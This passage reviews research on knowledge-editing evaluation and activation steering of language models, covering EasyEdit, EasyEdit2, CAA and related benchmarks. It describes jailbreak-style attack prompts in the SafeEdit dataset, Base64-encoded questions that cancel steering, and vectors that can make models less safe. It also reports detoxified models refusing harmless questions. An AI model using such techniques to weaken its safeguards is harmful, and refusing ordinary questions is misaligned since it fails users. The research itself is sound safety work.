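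All these corrections left the scoring procedure alone, and the most serious criticism concerns that procedure. EasyEdit's original evaluation uses teacher forcing: before the model predicts each token, the software supplies the correct preceding tokens. Suppose an edit should make the model name Horacio Coppola as Grete Stern's husband, and the name splits into three tokens:

| Part of the answer supplied | Model's next token | Correct token | Mark |
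|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Walter | Horacio | 0 |
| Horacio | Copp | Copp | 1 |
| Horacio Copp | ola | ola | 1 |

The model scores 66.67 even though its first word was the wrong name. In ordinary use, nobody would replace "Walter" with "Horacio", so the model would probably continue with a surname for Walter.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such conveniences inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited only the answers that a model had got wrong. They used EasyEdit to run six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

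On QAEdit, average reliability was 95.6% with the traditional scoring and 38.9% with a realistic test. The average also fell on ZsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new questions in QAEdit were not the main cause of the drop. For Llama 2 on QAEdit, FT-M scored highest at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5%, while WISE scored 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

The realistic test differs from the old one in four ways. It puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write the whole answer, uses another language model as the judge and lets the edited model decide when to stop. The old scoring cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues tested these changes separately on Llama 3 with 3,000 questions. Put in order, their results show how reliability falls as each change joins the ones before it:

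| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| With a model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| With free stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Cutting off the output hides more errors than teacher forcing does for every method except GRACE, though teacher forcing gets most of the attention. Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting the model stop on its own lowers it by 23. The edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with 1 April, then added that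 1 April ends at noon on 2 April.

Some of this loss occurs because the model has learned the fact but doesn't stop after stating it. The user still gets a bad answer if nonsense follows the correct name. With no instruction, FT-M's score fell from 100% to 20.2% when the model was left to end its own answer, and adding an instruction raised it to 52.8%. A better prompt or some training on where to stop might recover more.

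Yang and colleagues' traditional scores also cast doubt on GRACE's generalization score of 0.43 in the earlier ZsRE table. In their tests, GRACE scored 31.9 on the same dataset with the chat version of the same model. Partial credit alone should lift a score well above 0.43, so that figure may be a proportion mistakenly listed as a percentage. Either way, GRACE generalizes poorly, since it scored only 2.9% under the realistic test.

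The results were far worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. ROME and MEMIT gave the new answer at most 0.2% of the time, and MEND never did. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but its locality was between 0.4% and 20.4%, so it kept many of the edits while changing most other answers. The collapse was also visible under the old scoring, where ROME scored no more than 11.4%.

He, Song and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They also let models generate freely, and they included models trained to reason. They found that methods that edit weights did poorly and that supplying the new facts as context was more robust. Yang and colleagues did not test prompting methods.

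EasyEdit's maintainers accepted the criticism. They wrote that the realistic test, which Yang contributed to the toolkit in March 2025, "better aligns with real-world requirements". They kept the old procedure alongside it, and the README's results tables still contain no scores from the new one. Zhang and colleagues say that their model generated its KnowEdit answers freely, whereas the README calls teacher forcing the original evaluation method. This difference matters little if the software still cut the answers to length, because with bare questions, removing teacher forcing alone did not lower FT-M's score and lowered ROME's by less than two points.

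In May 2025 the maintainers published a blog post, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing: Charting the Next Steps*, on where the research should go. The README's list of planned work emphasizes locality and portability.

### Half a million edits

Keeping a model up to date can take many more than a thousand edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. The five models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, initially got about 82% of the questions wrong.

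Thede and colleagues built their experiments on EasyEdit's code. On Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within a few hundred edits. WISE, which is designed for long sequences of edits, avoided a collapse, but within the first 10,000 edits the model was back to answering about as well as it had before any editing.

Two simpler approaches did better across all five models. The first was retrieval, which stores the new questions and answers outside the model and adds the two closest matches to each prompt. As expected, it was nearly perfect on the edited questions, since their answers were already stored. It also scored 78.6% on rephrasings and 66.2% on questions reworded in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Even with the full collection stored, retrieval at most doubled the answering time.

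The second was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It doesn't slow down answering, and it worked well for about the first 100,000 edits before it too began to forget. Thede and colleagues largely prevented the forgetting by blending each new set of weights with the earlier ones, and the blended version outperformed plain LoRA beyond about 100,000 edits.

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* offers a reason why fine-tuning had looked weak in earlier comparisons. Editing studies usually trained a model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved to the next and never went back. This overtrains the model on each fact and lets later facts overwrite earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary fine-tuning does, improved the results substantially. Thede and colleagues trained this way, with ten passes over each period's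 changes.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Thede and colleagues tested AlphaEdit or UltraEdit, two of EasyEdit's newer methods, so their comparisons don't show how well these methods work. UltraEdit's developers say it can handle millions of edits. An independent run of UltraEdit on WikiBigEdit with free generation would be a good test of that claim.

### Whether models reason with the new facts

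Retrieval did not solve the portability problem. WikiBigEdit includes questions that join two edited facts, for example that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The combined question, "Who makes the thing that podcasts are named after?", doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a search for similar questions tends to miss the second fact. Retrieval found both facts for only 10% of these questions. Even when it did, the models rarely combined them, and accuracy stayed close to its level before the update.

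*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* reports that models whose weights have been edited often become worse at reasoning about the new fact. It attributes this to training that overfits some tokens of the answer sooner than others, and proposes adjusting the training target for each token.

*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines whether models can recall individual facts after an edit that inserts a whole passage of text. The edited models depend heavily on the wording that surrounded a fact during editing. When a question asks for the fact directly, without that wording, they struggle to recall it, especially if it came late in the passage. A model that cannot recall a fact when asked directly has little chance of using it in a longer argument.

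The paper attributes this partly to teacher forcing, a standard training practice. To learn the tenth sentence of a passage, the model reads the correct first nine, which make the tenth easier to predict. The training error is then low even though the model has not learned the fact, so the editing method does too little to store it. Shuffling the sentences produced the same pattern, which rules out the explanation that later sentences were simply easier. The paper proposes FOVEATED, which can be added to existing editing methods. It disrupts the model's information about the positions of earlier sentences during editing, so that the model relies on them less.

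## Detoxification and the steering tools of EasyEdit2

EasyEdit can change a model's behaviour, such as whether it answers a harmful request, as well as the facts it gives. ROME and MEMIT don't apply directly to this task, because a harmful request may run to several sentences and have no single subject to serve as a key. ZJUNLP therefore developed a separate weight-editing method in 2024. In 2025 it released EasyEdit2, which steers behaviour without changing the weights.

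### Editing a model to refuse harmful requests

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detoxification method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), and a dataset for testing it, SafeEdit. The dataset combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts written to trick a model into complying. Each entry also has a safe and an unsafe answer. To score the results, the researchers trained a classifier that separates safe from unsafe answers with about 97% accuracy.

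DINM needs only one entry to make an edit. It runs the safe and unsafe answers through the model and finds the layer where their activations differ most. It then trains one MLP matrix in that layer for a few steps and freezes all other weights. The training minimizes:

L = c·L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is −log P(safe answer | attack), which falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. L_keep measures how far the model's output on an ordinary question has moved from the original, and c sets the balance between the two terms. DINM also ends every question with a short instruction to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

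On variations of the attack used in the edit, the share of safe answers rose from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral 7B. Part of this gain comes from the added instruction. The next table averages the original attack and four kinds of variation:

| Safe answers (%) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Instruction only | 64.8 | 71.6 |
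| Weight edit only | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Both (DINM) | 88.6 | 96.6 |

The weight edit alone produces more safe answers on average than the instruction alone, but not in the hardest test, which pairs a new question with a new attack prompt. In that test, the instruction produced 74.8% safe answers on Mistral and the edit produced 60.6%. On Llama the results were close, at 55.3% for the instruction and 52.2% for the edit.

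Wang and colleagues call the harm to general ability relatively minor. That is fair for Llama, which lost about two points on both trivia questions and summaries, but Mistral's trivia accuracy fell from 51.2% to 47.5% and its summarization score fell by a fifth. The edited models also tended to repeat themselves and sometimes refused harmless questions. For example, when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually apologized and said they had no opinions.

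Conventional safety training can do more damage than DINM. In a separate test on Mistral, DPO, which trains a model on many pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made 93.7% of answers safe but cut trivia accuracy to 6.1%. DINM made 97.1% of answers safe and kept trivia accuracy at 42.9%.

### How EasyEdit2 differs from the first version

A DINM edit stays in the weights and has one fixed strength. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, describe a framework that changes a model's activations while it runs. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing accepted the paper for its 2025 demonstration track. The framework has four main parts:

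- The **steering vector generator** turns examples of a trait into a steering vector, a direction to add to the model's activations.
- The **steering vector applier** adds one or more vectors each time the model runs, and can add a prompt as well.
- The **library** stores ready-made vectors and can merge several into one, for example to make a model both safer and more cheerful.
- The **evaluators** score the output with fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model, such as GPT-4.

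Removing the vector restores the original model exactly. The user can adjust the strength of the effect with a single number, or reverse its direction by making that number negative. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the first EasyEdit, which they describe as permanently altering the model. That description fits ROME, MEMIT and DINM, but it fits SERAC, IKE and GRACE less well because they already left the original weights unchanged.

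EasyEdit2 can steer safety, sentiment, personality, reasoning style, factual answers and language features, such as whether the model replies in English or Chinese. In one example from the paper, steering shortens a model's reasoning about whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. The original model correctly answers 9.8 after a long explanation. The steered output is much shorter, but it ends with "The integers are equal."

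### Contrastive Activation Addition

One of the framework's core methods is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). It starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. The generator runs each answer through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Write h⁺ for an activation from a positive example and h⁻ for one from a negative example. The steering vector is the difference between their averages:

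v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The two answers in a pair share a question, so much of what the activations hold about its topic and wording cancels in the subtraction. What remains should mostly reflect the trait. During use, the applier changes each activation h at that layer to:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. Suppose the layer has two dimensions, and its activations average (3, 1) on the positive examples and (1, 2) on the negative ones. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (0, 4) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1, 3.5). With λ = −0.5, it becomes (−1, 4.5), moving away from the trait.

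CAA adds the same vector for every prompt, whereas ROME's change to an MLP layer's output depends on how much the input overlaps with the edited subject's key, and is zero for some inputs. CAA is therefore better suited to a general trait, such as politeness, than to a single fact. It also has no built-in way to avoid adding the vector for questions where the trait is unwanted.

### The other methods and the first results

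Xu and colleagues compared CAA with three other methods. Steering Target Atoms (STA) starts from a CAA vector and refines it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. LM-Steer learns a linear transformation of the model's output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word piece. It needs extra training and labelled data. In automatic prompting, a language model writes an instruction describing the trait, and the software places it before the user's text instead of using a vector.

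The group tested the methods on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For safety, they built the vectors from 2,000 online comments and had the models continue 1,200 prompts that often lead to toxic text. The defence rate is the percentage of continuations that an automatic toxicity scorer rated below 0.5. For sentiment, they used 2,000 film-review sentences and measured how often a classifier judged the output positive. The fluency score is based on the variety of word sequences in the output.

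| Model and method | Defence rate | Fluency (safety) | Positive sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 58.29 | 4.619 | 59.38 | 4.901 |
| Gemma, CAA | 64.72 | 4.662 | 72.76 | 4.949 |
| Gemma, STA | 63.55 | 4.672 | 72.78 | 4.954 |
| Gemma, LM-Steer | 63.80 | 4.422 | 60.38 | 4.147 |
| Gemma, automatic prompt | 58.96 | 4.481 | 66.96 | 4.021 |
| Qwen, unsteered | 58.38 | 4.708 | 55.54 | 5.029 |
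| Qwen, CAA | 66.88 | 4.371 | 66.32 | 5.050 |
| Qwen, LM-Steer | 73.47 | 4.425 | 59.38 | 3.320 |
| Qwen, automatic prompt | 60.13 | 4.676 | 62.16 | 4.140 |

CAA is the most consistent method here. LM-Steer has the best defence rate on Qwen, but on the sentiment task it raised positive outputs by less than four points while fluency fell from 5.029 to 3.320. Every method improved safety only modestly, and with CAA more than a third of Gemma's continuations still failed the toxicity test. The experiment didn't measure general ability, and its fluency score can't detect an answer that reads well but ignores the question.

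According to the paper's abstract, a single example is enough to control a model's responses, but these vectors came from 2,000 examples. A single pair can produce a vector, but that vector will also include anything peculiar to the pair.

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), another group at Zhejiang University, compared their rival toolkit's speed with EasyEdit2's. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors at every layer. Given one input at a time, EasyEdit2 produced 29 to 34 word pieces per second and EasySteer 53 to 57, about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many. EasySteer's advertised speed-up of 10.8 to 22.3 times is relative to two other tools in batch processing, which EasyEdit2 did not support at the time. These figures may be out of date, because the July 2026 upgrade extended EasyEdit2's support for vLLM, which EasySteer also uses.

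### Why more strength can give worse results

Xu and colleagues warn that a larger λ does not consistently improve the outcome and can make the model unstable. One reason, which the small example shows, is that a strength that suits one prompt can be too large for another. Multiplying an activation by v, number by number, and adding the results gives a rough score for the trait. The positive average (3, 1) scores 5 and the negative average (1, 2) scores 0. The activation (0, 4) scores −4 and needs λ = 1.8 to reach 5, but an activation that starts at (1, 2) needs only λ = 1 and would overshoot to 9 at λ = 1.8.

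Several of EasyEdit2's developers later studied what happens when steering is too strong. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steering's effect on preference, which is how strongly the model favours the wanted trait over its opposite, from its effect on utility, which is how likely the model is to produce a sensible answer of either kind. The paper measures both from the probabilities of two matched answers.

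Suppose a model asked for a restaurant review gives one cheerful answer a probability of 6% and its gloomy counterpart 2%. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.) The preference is 3 to 1 and the utility is 8%. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, the preference rises to 9 to 1, but the utility falls to 1%. The model now favours the cheerful answer over the gloomy one more strongly, but is much less likely to write a usable review.

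As steering strength increased from zero, preference rose in a nearly straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest close to zero and declined in both directions. Scaling the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors.

The proposed explanation is that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and its later layers have learned to handle only that region. A small step along v keeps the activations in or near the region, while a large step moves them out of it. Equations based on this idea matched the measured curves closely in most cases. But the preference equation has nine adjustable numbers, which makes a close match weaker evidence for the explanation.

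The group used the analysis to design SPLIT, a way of training a steering vector instead of calculating it by subtraction. Write L₊ for the model's error on the answer with the trait and L₋ for its error on the opposite answer. SPLIT minimizes:

L = aL₊ + bL₋ + g·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term pushes the wanted answer ahead of the other until the gap reaches θ. The weights a, b and g set the balance between the terms. SPLIT reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. On a test that combines the trait, instruction-following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 on both Gemma and Qwen, while vectors from simple subtraction scored 1.06 and 1.00. SPLIT's advantage over RePS, an earlier training method, is much smaller. RePS scored higher in two of the six comparisons, which include tests of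 fine-tuned weights.

### Broad traits and exact words

Steering also works less well as the request becomes more specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark with 72 targets across personality, sentiment and language features. They used EasyEdit2 to run and score the steering methods. The benchmark has three levels of detail. At the first, the model should express a general trait, such as enthusiasm; at the second, it should do so in a certain way, such as with celebratory emphasis; and at the third, it should include an exact expression, such as "hooray".

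Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three is low if any one of them is low. Averaged over the three subject areas, the results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Method | General trait | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Subtraction, as in CAA | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
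| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Plain prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Subtraction matched a plain prompt on general traits but had almost no effect when the target was an exact expression. Qwen and Llama models showed the same decline. A constant push can probably make every sentence a little more enthusiastic, but it doesn't indicate when to write a particular word. A prompt is therefore the better first choice for anything a user can state in a sentence, and it requires no access to activations. Steering's main advantage is its adjustable strength. SteerEval covers only single questions with one target each, so it doesn't show which approach lasts better through a long conversation.

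### Independent tests of reliability

Researchers outside the project have tested CAA under stricter conditions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest setting that kept losses on three general-ability tests within a limit, then checked it on new questions. The study covered four models and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for 56 cases in total.

With a limit of one percentage point, no steering was the best choice in 32 cases. Of the other 24, only nine kept both the behavioural effect and the general ability on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of the 56 cases passed, and 43 passed with a limit of five. The one-point result is partly due to the size of the tests, which were too small to confidently rule out such a slight loss. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviours, so the CAA vectors carried information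 about them.

The settings chosen under the three-point limit also lowered accuracy on written maths problems, which were not among the three tests, by an average of ten points. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers, steering could both raise and lower sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as intended. Hallucination scores rose slightly whichever way Raj steered.

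Some behaviours are harder to steer because the differences between their paired examples point in different directions. For example, two pairs with differences of (4, −1) and (0, −1) average to (2, −1), which points in neither pair's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that CAA fails mainly for this reason, not because the differences vary in size. Users can therefore compare the directions of their example pairs before relying on a vector.

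In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one fixed steering strength for each method, as a company running a steered model probably would. In the refusal tests, CAA raised the share of intended answers on all four models, for example from 66% to 78% on Llama 2 7B Chat. It still failed the benchmark's controllability standard on all four, because the standard also requires a high final score and stable results across inputs. CAA met the standard for preserving general ability on every model.

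In the same benchmark, CAA's effect largely disappeared when the questions were written in Base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. The models chose the intended answer to these questions about half the time. This may be weak evidence about steering, since models of this size may not be able to read Base64 reliably.

### Side effects on other behaviour

A steering vector for one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) applied five steering methods, including CAA, to three models and measured nine areas of safety-related behaviour. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. These side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, so a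 test on one model doesn't reliably predict the effects on another.

Reasoning scores in that study changed by less than 2%, which seems to conflict with the ten-point loss in maths that Raj found. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts, and their main reasoning tests were multiple choice. A maths problem requires many correct steps in a row, so small disturbances have more chances to cause an error.

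Applying a vector only when a prompt resembles the target cases often reduced the side effects. This worked poorly for social bias, because the target prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that ordinary prompts also triggered the steering. Another approach changes the vector's effect inside the model. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a method that keeps over 95% of the steering effect and limits the loss of general ability to less than 10%.

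### Misuse and the developers' position

Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that CAA vectors can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the behaviour they target. EasyEdit2's developers acknowledge the risk in their paper's ethics statement. They write that anyone steering a model with the framework should prioritise rigorous safety inspections and ethical safeguards, though the MIT licence does not require them.
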